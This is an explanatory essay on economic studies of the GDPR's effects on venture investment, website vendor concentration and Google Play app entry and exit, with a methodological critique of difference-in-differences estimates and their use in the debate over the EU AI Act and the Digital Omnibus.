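# Studies of the GDPR's effect on innovation and their use in the debate over the EU AI Act

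## The GDPR, the AI Act and how the effects of a law are measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Economists have tried to measure its effects on investment in young firms, the supply of new apps and competition between technology companies. Supporters and opponents of the EU's AI Act of 2024 now argue over the economists' figures. How strong those figures are as evidence depends on what the two laws require of firms and on how economists estimate a law's effect from raw counts of deals or apps.

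### What the GDPR requires

A firm needs one of six legal grounds to collect or use personal data. The best known is the person's consent. Others include carrying out a contract with that person and "legitimate interest", which requires the firm to weigh its own purpose against the person's interests and rights. People can ask a firm for a copy of the data it holds on them and demand that it correct errors. In many cases they can also make it delete the data or hand them over in a form that a competitor can read. The firm must also keep the data secure and report most breaches to a national data protection authority within 72 hours. For serious violations, the authority can fine the firm up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

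The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU. A company in California or Seoul with no European office must comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or tracks their behavior there. This rule was meant to protect users, but it makes the law's effects hard to measure.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. Most researchers who study its effects start the "after" period on the second date, because authorities could not fine anyone under it before then. But firms had already had the text for two years by then. If a founder read it in 2017 and gave up on a product, that loss falls in the "before" period, and the measured drop is smaller than the real one.

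### Why economists expected small firms to suffer

Much of the cost of complying with a law like the GDPR does not depend on how many customers a firm has. The firm has to list what data it holds and why, renegotiate contracts with suppliers, build a way for users to download or delete their records, and pay a lawyer to check the result. Suppose this work costs €100,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in €1 million a year and 0.01% for one that takes in €1 billion. In practice, the larger company would spend far more than €100,000 because it runs more products in more countries, but economists expected the cost per euro of revenue to fall as firms grow.

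Fixed costs also affect which products exist. A founder who expects a new product to earn €80,000 a year above its running costs will launch it if there is no law to comply with, but if compliance costs €100,000 a year, the founder will drop it and an investor who makes the same calculation will not fund it.

Limits on data can also cut revenue, because advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about. A free app that shows a million advertisements a month at €2 per thousand earns €2,000. If many users refuse tracking and the average price drops to €1.20, the same number of advertisements earns €1,200. Large platforms are partly protected because they hold data from their own logged-in users and rely less on information bought from others.

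The economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker formalized the argument in 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR. In their model, users must make some effort to give consent to each firm they deal with. A large firm that offers many services asks once for all of them, while a specialist's users make that effort for a single service. They found that this disadvantage is greatest where advertising funds the product, because a small firm that charges nothing cannot compensate users with a lower price.

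The GDPR may also help smaller firms in some ways. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had turned into its own national law, so a startup selling across Europe now has one main text to read. It also exempts firms with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping. Users who trust the rules may share more data, though the value of this to a new company is hard to estimate. Theory predicts fairly clearly which firms bear the larger burden relative to their size, but not how large that burden is.

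### The AI Act

The AI Act sets duties according to what an AI system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, are legal but require most of the compliance work: risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are mainly subject to duties to inform users, and the many remaining systems are subject to almost none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Their providers must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also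 assess and reduce serious risks. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Like the GDPR, it applies to foreign companies that sell into the EU.

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening both the GDPR and the AI Act. Its package, the Digital Omnibus, would also amend the EU's cookie rules and its Data Act, and the Commission said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The Commission put the AI changes and most of the data changes into separate bills, which have moved at very different speeds.

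The AI bill is now law. The European Parliament announced its approval on 16 June 2026 in its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had also approved the bill by the end of that month. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. The table combines dates from the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with dates from the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026.

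| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None (new) | 2 December 2026 |
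| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is mostly practical. A firm that follows an approved technical standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. Without a standard, the firm has to work out what the law requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. In the preamble to the amending law, EU lawmakers wrote that delays with standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

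They also accepted the argument about fixed costs, at least in part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. For small mid-caps, the upper limit on most fines is now the lower of a fixed sum and a share of revenue. The GDPR uses the higher of the two, so a firm with €2 million in annual revenue could in theory be fined ten times that amount, although authorities must keep fines proportionate.

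The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo had criticized the AI Act as overregulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the Act's amendments more cosmetic than real because they postpone the high-risk duties and leave most of the substance in place.

The changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and to add clearer rules on pseudonymization (replacing names with codes). They would also make it easier to train AI on personal data and would limit cookie banners (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*; Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Rudl thinks the position would weaken data protection, while the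 Irish minister Helen McEntee said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

The Parliament has yet to settle its own position. By October its members had proposed more than 1,000 changes to the GDPR and cookie provisions, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, which wants a stronger package, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused because of divisions within the EPP, the Parliament's largest political group. Once the Parliament has a position, it must still negotiate a common text with the Council, and both must then approve that text, so a final law before 2027 looks very unlikely.

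*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that the Commission made the proposal without first comprehensively assessing its impact. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can measure their effects yet. People in this debate therefore cite studies of the GDPR, another EU digital law with large fines and worldwide reach, for which there are more than eight years of data. The most prominent person to do so is Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness.

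### Difference-in-differences

Counting European deals or apps before and after May 2018 does not measure the GDPR's effect, because much else changed in the same months. Interest rates and investors' enthusiasm for technology, for example, vary over time. Economists therefore estimate what would have happened without the law by using a control group of firms or places that it does not cover. The most common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the group under the law with the change in the control group over the same period.

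Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors made 100 venture deals a month in the EU before the law and 100 in the United States. (A venture deal is one round of funding for a young company.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| United States | 100 | 120 | +20% |

European deals fell by 10 percent, from 100 a month to 90. If the EU would otherwise have grown as the United States did, it would have had 120 a month. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a reduction of 30 deals a month, or 25 percent of the expected number, and 20 of those 30 are growth that did not happen. The headline "European deals fell by a quarter" would be wrong, because the observed fall was 10 percent.

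In practice researchers have many months, countries and industries, and they run a regression, often of this form:

ln(deals) = country effect + month effect + β × (EU and after May 2018) + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as the larger size of the American market. The month effect accounts for changes that affected all countries at once. The coefficient β measures the extra change in the EU after the law applied. With the invented numbers, β is ln(90/100) − ln(120/100), or about −0.29. Because the equation uses logarithms, this corresponds to a fall of 25 percent, though readers of such studies sometimes misread it as 29 percent.

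The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the law. Researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot observe the EU without the GDPR after May 2018. They usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before, which can support the assumption but cannot rule out a later shock to one group. The United States, for example, cut its corporate tax sharply from January 2018. If the tax cut had produced 10 of the 120 American deals in the example, the right benchmark for Europe would be 110, and the estimated effect would shrink from 25 to 18 percent. Adding more EU countries to the data provides only limited help, because the law began to apply in all of them on the same day.

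### The search for an untouched control group

A control group should also be unaffected by the law, but many American startups have European users and had to comply with the GDPR. If the law reduced the number of American deals, the American figure is too low a benchmark. For example, if there would have been 130 American deals without the GDPR instead of 120, Europe's 90 deals represent a fall of 31 percent, and the study that reports 25 percent understates the harm.

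The comparison can also overstate the fall in Europe, because investors who turn away from European startups may put the money into American ones. If 5 of the 120 American deals moved there from Europe because of the law, the benchmark should be 115 and the true fall in Europe is 22 percent. Both errors can occur at once, and the deal counts alone do not show which is larger.

Researchers can partly address this problem by leaving out American firms that sell to Europeans, where the data identify them, or by comparing firms that depend heavily on personal data with firms that do not. Each choice changes what the estimate means. Comparing two groups of European firms, for instance, misses any harm that both suffered. The problem is worst for products sold worldwide through a single store, as most phone apps are, since a developer who abandons an app because of European rules usually abandons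 it for American users too.

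## Venture funding and market concentration after the GDPR

Six months after the GDPR began to apply, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) published an early estimate of its effect on European startups in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. They used a difference-in-differences design with the United States as the control group. Their data came from Crunchbase, a commercial database of young technology companies, and covered July 2017 to September 2018, about ten months before the law applied and four after. They counted weekly deals in 24 EU countries, including Britain, and in the American states and Washington, D.C.

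"The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment" found that European startups closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week after May 2018 than they would have if they had followed the American trend. It also reported a 39.6 percent fall in the money raised per deal, but that figure is a coefficient of −0.396 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of about 33 percent.

The estimated fall in the number of deals is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 28 percent. The estimate comes from a Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros, because many countries had weeks with no deals. With ordinary least squares, the fall was 9.07 percent and significant only at the 10 percent level. The fall grew to 22.8 percent when the analysis excluded May 2018, the month in which Google, Apple and other platforms tightened their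 own rules for app developers. The dollar totals depend heavily on a few very large rounds. The estimated weekly loss per country and industry group was $13.9 million, but only $3.38 million when each weekly total was capped at $175 million.

The results by age only partly fit the argument about fixed compliance costs. Deals fell by 19 percent for companies up to three years old, which is consistent with the argument. But they fell by 29.5 percent for companies older than nine years, which should find compliance easier, and did not change significantly for companies in between.

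The 2018 paper also estimates that the GDPR reduced employment in young European startups by between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs. The authors divided the estimated annual loss of investment by the amount these startups raise per employee, between $0.123 million and $1.02 million a year. The range is wide because Crunchbase records staff numbers only in bands, such as 10 to 50. The authors call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They did not observe any layoffs or subtract jobs that the law created, such as those for privacy officers.

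### The 2021 article

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version that the three economists published in *Marketing Science*, adds a second database, VentureXpert, and covers January 2014 to April 2019, which gives it a much longer baseline. According to the announcement by its publisher, INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), European startups closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones. This figure is compatible with the 2018 estimate because it lies within that estimate's confidence interval.

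The fall was larger in the groups where the authors expected it to be:

| European deals | Fall relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All | 26.1% |
| More data-related ventures | about 31% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |
| Ventures up to three years old | 30.3% |

The gap between data-related ventures and the average is fairly small. If about a third of European deals were data-related, as in the same researchers' later work, the remaining deals must have fallen by roughly 24 percent to produce an average fall of 26.1 percent. The GDPR may have hurt almost everyone, since nearly every company holds some customer data, or something else may have been holding back European deals in general.

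The timing somewhat supports the first explanation. Wagman told INFORMS that deals for companies selling to consumers dropped significantly after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while deals for companies selling to other businesses dropped only once it applied. Consumer companies hold more personal data and had more reason to react early.

The GDPR's effect on venture deals was largest in the first six months after May 2018, and only some of it persisted over the next six. Investors may have delayed some deals until they saw how strictly the authorities would enforce the law. In a summary of their work, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) reported that first funding rounds, which get a company started, fell by 17.8 percent.

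Wagman described the unadjusted trends in *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger. The number of European deals fell outright. From 2017 to 2018, the total amount invested stayed flat in Europe but grew by 50 percent in the United States and elsewhere, which amounts to a relative fall of a third for Europe. Monthly investments in European startups working on privacy and data security rose by 50 percent, but these startups were too few to offset the decline in other fields.

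### American investors in European startups

Jia, Jin and Wagman suspected that foreign investors would be the quickest to leave, because a fund in California knows less than a fund in Paris about how the French authority will apply the law and has to pay someone to find out. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, a 2019 draft of their second study, compared deals by the location of the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking. European deals with a lead investor from outside the EU fell by 22.2 percent, against 12.1 percent for deals with a lead investor from the startup's own country.

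By June 2025 the study had a fourth author, Mario Leccese, and data to the end of 2019. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, estimated that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent and those led by EU investors by 13 percent, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. American investors led only about 1.5 of the 6.5 deals in an average EU country each month, so these estimates imply that roughly two thirds of the lost deals were European-led, where the evidence of a decline is weaker.

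Some American investors stayed but switched to joining funding rounds that Europeans led. This was the main reason that the probability of a round including both American and EU investors rose by about 37 percent.

The paper has since changed again. Yongjang Kyle Seo has replaced Jia among the authors, and Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), who kept the title, now use a triple-difference design. This design compares Europe with the United States twice, once for industries that depend heavily on data and once for industries that do not, and then compares the two results. With invented numbers:

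| Industries | Deals in Europe | Deals in the US | Europe relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to data rules | 100 → 80 | 100 → 120 | −33% |
| Less exposed | 100 → 90 | 100 → 108 | −17% |

European deals in the exposed industries are at 67 percent of the level that the American trend implies, and deals in the less exposed industries are at 83 percent. The ratio of the two is about 0.8, so the triple-difference estimate is a fall of about 20 percent. This estimate excludes the 17 percent shortfall in the less exposed industries, on the assumption that something other than the GDPR caused it, such as a weak European economy or the American tax cut of 2018. This resolves much of the doubt about the earlier figures, but it also excludes any harm the GDPR did to all industries equally.

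The revised headline figure, a relative decline of 19.2 percent, covers only funding rounds that had at least one American investor and no EU investor, in data-exposed European industries. The June 2025 version found that rounds with both American and EU investors had become more common, so some of the missing rounds may have gone ahead with an EU investor added. Those startups would still have received funding, even though their rounds would count toward the decline. Jin and colleagues therefore emphasize the loss of American lead investors, who evaluate a company and organize its financing, as well as the loss of capital.

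### Did the money move to the United States?

Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a comparison with the United States overstates the loss if investors moved money from European startups to American ones.

The possible error is limited because the American market is larger. About two thirds of the deals in the follow-up study's sample were American. Suppose that without the law there would have been 100 European and 200 American deals, and that every deal Europe lost reappeared in the United States. If Europe lost 19 deals, it would have 81 and America would have 219, and the measured fall relative to America would be 26 percent. The true loss in this extreme case would be about 19 percent, smaller than the published figure but still large.

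The study also replaced the United States as the control group with the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, and found a similarly large fall. If the American benchmark had been badly inflated, the fall should have been clearly smaller in this comparison. The check also makes it less likely that the American tax cut produced the result. It is not conclusive, because capital could have moved to Israel or India as well, and venture funding in China has its own booms and slumps.

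There are signs that some investment moved from Europe to the United States. In the data of Jia and colleagues, deals with only American investors became more common in the United States after May 2018 and less common in Europe. Deals with only EU investors declined in both places, which does not suggest a general move of European capital to the United States. In their 2021 summary, Jia and colleagues noted that a country that exports capital may keep more of it at home when other countries tighten their data rules, so each government has a reason to stay lax even if all of them would be better off with strict rules.

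The data end in 2019, so none of these estimates can show whether the loss lasted. Wagman told AdExchanger that he and his co-authors had extended the series through 2020, and that European investment had stayed low while American investment recovered from its fall early in the pandemic. By then, lockdowns and government aid differed so much between Europe and the United States that the gap is weak evidence of the GDPR's effect.

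Jia and Wagman both disclosed support for the 2018 paper from the NET Institute, which funds research on network industries. Wagman also disclosed support from Data Catalyst, a policy research group. In the 2019 and June 2025 versions of the follow-up, both thanked Data Catalyst for its support. The journal has published replication files for the 2021 article, so other researchers can rerun its estimates.

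### Which suppliers websites kept

Other economists studied the market for website technology. A typical news site loads code from dozens of outside vendors that sell its advertising space, count its visitors or host its videos, and many of these vendors receive personal data. Researchers can identify a site's vendors by loading the page and recording the connections it makes, so they do not have to rely on what companies choose to report.

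*Privacy & Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (*Management Science*, 2023), covers more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Market concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly in services that use personal data, as Google and Facebook gained relative share.

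A vendor can gain market share without gaining customers if sites drop its competitors. If 100 sites each use Google and three small vendors, Google has 100 of the 400 connections, or 25 percent. If every site then drops one small vendor, Google has 100 of 300, or 33 percent.

Sites had several reasons to drop small vendors first. Under the GDPR, a site can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so each vendor adds a contract to check and a risk. This burden is similar for large and small vendors, but a large advertising network brings in more advertisers and is harder to replace. A large vendor can also afford lawyers and compliance tools that reassure its customers. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), an Amazon-funded review of GDPR research, similarly argues that larger firms may become less willing to work with small suppliers whose compliance they doubt.

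Johnson and his co-authors found that the sites' consent banners did not account for the increase in concentration. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker theorized that large firms gain because users have to make an effort to consent, but in this case websites made the choice that favored large firms, before any user clicked.

By the end of 2018, websites' use of vendors and the concentration of the vendor market had both returned to about their pre-GDPR levels, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Sites may have cut vendors as a precaution in May 2018 and restored them when few fines followed.

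Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold, Michail Batikas and Tobias Kretschmer studied a larger sample of more than 110,000 websites in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, a 2022 article in *Marketing Science*. They also found that sites cut their connections to vendors. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less, and its market share in advertising and analytics grew. Their data end six months after the GDPR began to apply, too early to show the full recovery that Johnson and his co-authors observed.

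Peukert and his co-authors also found cuts at websites that the GDPR did not cover, which is direct evidence that the law also affected firms in the usual control group. Some difference between European and American sites remains, however. According to the review *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), persistent tracking has decreased in the EU, while sites based in the United States still use far more trackers.

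The increase in concentration may have lasted longer among websites. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), a study of website visits, found that concentration rose most between three and nine months after the GDPR applied and was still higher after 18 months. The effects varied widely by industry. After three months, gambling sites had lost almost 20 percent of their visits on average, while sites for business and consumer services had gained some.

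### Profits and published content

Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2024) used company accounts to measure how much smaller firms lost, which Google's larger market share does not show. Decarolis and Firullo report that the pair found average falls of 8 percent in profits and 2 percent in sales at firms exposed to the GDPR. Small and medium-sized firms bore most of the loss, and there was no significant effect on the largest technology companies. For a firm that keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, an 8 percent fall in profit equals 0.8 percent of revenue. That is a noticeable cost but would rarely close a healthy business, though a startup without profits has less room to absorb it.

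If limits on tracking reduce online publishers' advertising income, publishers should eventually produce less, a harm that readers would notice. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver gave reason to expect this. In work that Decarolis and Firullo summarize, they estimated that the GDPR reduced web traffic by 11.7 percent and online shops' revenue by 13.3 percent. Vincent Lefrère and co-authors tested for the effect on publishers by following news and media websites in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. They found a small relative decline in pages viewed per visitor at European sites towards the end of the period, but no significant effect on the amount of new content or on how much people engaged with it on social media.

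Publishers may have coped in ways that shifted part of the burden to readers, such as showing more advertisements per page or selling subscriptions. Still, they were among the businesses most dependent on tracking, and they went on publishing about as much as their American counterparts, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest predictions of damage.

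## Apps on the Google Play Store after the GDPR

About a third of the apps in the Google Play Store disappeared in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) attributed this and a halving in the number of new apps to the GDPR. The four economists tracked 4.1 million apps quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019.

No complete list of the store's apps existed, so the economists built one. They looked up every app on a partial list and added the "similar apps" that Google suggested, continuing until the suggestions contained only newly launched apps. For each app they recorded the price, the permissions it requested, the number of user ratings and the range within which its total installations fell. The store does not show how much people use an app, so they used the number of new ratings each quarter as a proxy.

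The economists found only 44 percent of new apps in the quarter they launched, and 89 percent within the first four quarters. A simple count would therefore show entry falling towards the end of the data even if developers were launching apps at the same rate. To avoid this, they compared groups of apps by counting only those found within the same time after launch, such as two quarters.

### Exit and entry

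The store grew from 2.1 million apps in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then lost almost a million, or 32 percent, by the end of 2018. This net loss reflects both exit, when existing apps disappear, and entry, when new ones launch.

Until the autumn of 2017, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 left. But the apps that disappeared around the time the GDPR began to apply had accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage. Developers know how many users their existing apps have, and they have little reason to pay for compliance when an app has few users.

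The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent after May 2018, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 60 percent. How much users lost depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they can, higher costs lead them to drop ideas that would have failed anyway. Otherwise, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of good ones.

In the Play Store data, about 50 of every 1,000 new apps became hits, reaching 100,000 installations within four quarters. A 47.2 percent fall in entry would leave 528 of those 1,000 apps, including all 50 hits if developers could predict success perfectly and about 26 if they could not predict it at all. The observed fall in hits was 40 percent, which corresponds to 30 hits, much closer to what would happen if developers could not predict success.

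| Measure, for apps launched after the GDPR applied | Change |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |
| Usage of new apps, unadjusted | −32.4% |

The economists relied mainly on the 45.3 percent fall in usage, which is statistically indistinguishable from the fall in entry. On this measure, the apps that developers never launched would have been as useful on average as those they did. Joel Waldfogel, one of the four, said in a Technology Policy Institute interview (*Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, 2022) that the mass exit was "not a big deal" because those apps had so few users. He was more concerned about the apps that never reached the market.

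The comparison assumes that nothing else was drawing users away from new apps. If people were sticking with the apps they already had, as they might in a maturing market, usage of new apps would have fallen even if developers had dropped only bad ideas.

Janßen and colleagues also found that usage per new app rose by about a quarter, and took this as a sign that higher costs were keeping out apps with small audiences. But the number of Android users also grew by a quarter between May 2017 and May 2019, from 2 billion to 2.5 billion, so usage per new app hardly changed relative to the number of potential users.

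### From missing apps to consumer surplus

Most apps are free, so what people pay is a poor measure of what they lose when an app is missing. The economists instead estimated consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The loss depends on how easily people can replace the missing app with another. If the store has 50 equally good flashlight apps, users lose almost nothing when 25 of them disappear.

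In the demand model, a parameter σ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely apps substitute for one another. At 1, they are perfect substitutes. The economists estimated σ at 0.361 from how usage per app changed with the number of apps in the store. In the model, consumer surplus is roughly proportional to the number of equally good apps raised to the power 1 − σ. Keeping 52.8 percent of apps would therefore preserve about 67 percent of the surplus (0.528^0.639).

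The full simulation started with the apps available in the second quarter of 2017 and removed 47.2 percent of them at random. Averaged over 500 draws, consumer surplus fell by 32 percent, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter.

The 32 percent loss is a simulated long-run result that nobody has observed. It describes a store in which the smaller groups of apps launched since the GDPR have replaced every earlier app. That would take years, as a tenth of the apps in the sample were about four years old or more. The simulation also assumes that new apps keep entering at the lower rate indefinitely.

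The result varies widely with the assumptions:

| Simulation | Long-run fall in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 32% |
| A third of apps removed instead of 47.2% | about 20% |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |

The 17.5 percent figure deserves at least as much attention as the headline figure. If apps were removed at random, the number of hits would fall as fast as the number of new apps, but hits fell by 40.0 percent and new apps by 43.7 percent. A correlation of only 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality is enough to reproduce both falls, and it cuts the estimated loss almost in half. The 13 percent figure is more hypothetical, because it assumes a value of 0.75 for σ, far above the economists' own estimate.

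The economists then compared the baseline loss with the value of better privacy. The loss is $28.74 a year for each of 2 billion users. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, before the GDPR and 1.32 after it. Earlier studies had valued avoiding one such permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. For someone with 45 apps, the improvement is worth between $1.13 and $11.25 a year.

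The gap between the estimated loss and the gain in privacy is uncertain. Converting surplus into dollars requires an estimate of how users respond to prices, and the economists say they lack confidence in theirs. If an app's success is partly predictable, the same calculation gives a loss of about $16, not far above the top of the range for privacy. Measuring privacy by permissions also leaves out other benefits of the GDPR, such as the right to have data deleted. Still, the gain in privacy may have been small. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) examined nearly two million Android apps in *Before and after GDPR* and found limited change in the presence of third-party tracking.

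Fewer apps also means less money spent on development, which consumer surplus does not count. An extra app can take most of its users from existing apps and add less value than it cost to build. Janßen and colleagues calculated that the store had too many apps before the GDPR if the true consumer surplus was less than 28 percent of their estimate. In that case, losing some apps could have been a net benefit.

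### Did Google remove the apps?

In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, argued that the study's findings were due to Google's clean-up of its store rather than the GDPR. They pointed to Google's improved review systems, which were catching more clones and other low-quality apps, and to its campaign against apps that broke its privacy rules.

Their best evidence is the timing. Daily counts from the analytics service AppBrain show that the store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, when it began a further decline of about 750,000 that lasted until October. So many developers had no obvious reason to withdraw their apps on the same day in March, whereas a bulk removal by Google would produce exactly such a drop. In the quarterly data,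 the losses of April and June appear as a single spike. The early losses also conflict with the economists' own theory, which predicts that developers will keep existing apps going until the law applies.

Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and dismissed them because the changes they knew of came in early 2017 or late 2019. They did not discuss the 2018 changes. In *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2018*, a post on Google's developer blog, Ahn (2019) reported that app suspensions rose by more than 66 percent that year. This increase is difficult to convert into a number of exits. Google said it took down more than 700,000 apps in 2017, but the economists counted only about 100,000 exits a quarter for most of that year, so many of the banned apps probably never entered their data.

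Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android in August 2018 and extended the rule to updates in November. Packt Hub, a site for programmers, explained at the time that existing apps without updates were unaffected. Kollnig and Binns were therefore wrong to write that Google's clean-up removed apps whose developers had not updated them for a recent version.

They also noted that Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR applied, continuing an earlier decline, while Google's lost a third. This comparison is weaker than it seems because Apple's store had fewer abandoned apps left to lose. Apple charges developers $99 a year and had been removing old apps since 2016, whereas Google charges $25 once, so abandoned apps had accumulated on its store for a decade. Developers would be least willing to update these apps to comply with a new law.

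Kollnig and Binns doubted that a European law could remove a third of the world's Android apps, because Europe supplied less than 18 percent of Play Store revenue. An app that earns almost nothing may not be worth any compliance cost, wherever its users live. But its developer could have withdrawn it from Europe alone, and the economists found that the missing apps had also disappeared from stores outside Europe.

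Most of the study's evidence on exit fits either explanation. Of the apps that requested at least one sensitive permission, 29.7 percent left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of those that requested none. The GDPR could have caused this difference, but Google was also removing apps that requested such permissions without a proper privacy policy. Even 15.6 percent is about four times the usual quarterly exit rate, although a privacy law should have affected those apps less. The apps that left had also received fewer updates than the rest, which is to be expected whether developers chose not to pay to fix them or Google's reviewers judged them to be of poor quality.

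A comparison by country also does not show whether the GDPR caused the exits. In the year after May 2018, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, depending on the country. The economists concluded that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced similar figures. They conceded that they had no control group.

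The economists' survey of about 650 German developers is more direct evidence. In the main text they report that one in seven removed an app because of the GDPR, but this includes temporary removals. Only 6.5 percent had permanently deleted one or more apps. The survey misses developers who had quit altogether, so the true share is probably higher, but it is still hard to see how it could explain the loss of a third of the store's apps. The GDPR probably contributed to the exits, particularly after 19 May, but the data do not show how much.

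Store policy can have effects of this size. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google Play shrank from 3.4 million apps to about 1.8 million between early 2024 and April 2025, after Google tightened its quality rules. An EU rule requiring developers to disclose their addresses took effect during the same period, but Apple also enforced it without a similar drop in apps, according to PhoneArena.

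### How much of the fall in entry was due to the GDPR?

The criticism does less to weaken the finding on entry. The number of new apps also fell on Apple's store, from about 200,000 a quarter until mid-2017 to about half that by late 2018. Janßen and colleagues argued that Google's policies could not explain a fall on both platforms. Kollnig and Binns compared only the total number of apps on Apple's store, which is a poor measure of entry.

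On Apple's store, however, the decline began before the GDPR took effect. New iOS apps fell by 29 percent in 2017, while new Android apps rose by 17 percent, according to Ariel (2018), in *iOS Developers Ship 29% Fewer Apps In 2017, The First Ever Decline*, an analysis by the app data company Appfigures. MacRumors (2018) reported that Apple was enforcing its rules more strictly and had restricted apps made from commercial templates. The economists found almost no discussion of the GDPR on developer forums before 2018, which suggests that developers were not holding back in anticipation of it. Apple's own rules are the likelier cause of the early decline. The number of new iOS apps kept falling in 2018, when the GDPR may have played a larger part.

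Google was also making it harder to launch an app. Ahn reported that rejected submissions rose by more than 55 percent in 2018. From August of that year, new apps had to target Android 8 or later (Greenaway, 2018, *Updating your games for modern Android*). Both changes would have reduced entry even without the GDPR, in the months that the study counts as post-GDPR.

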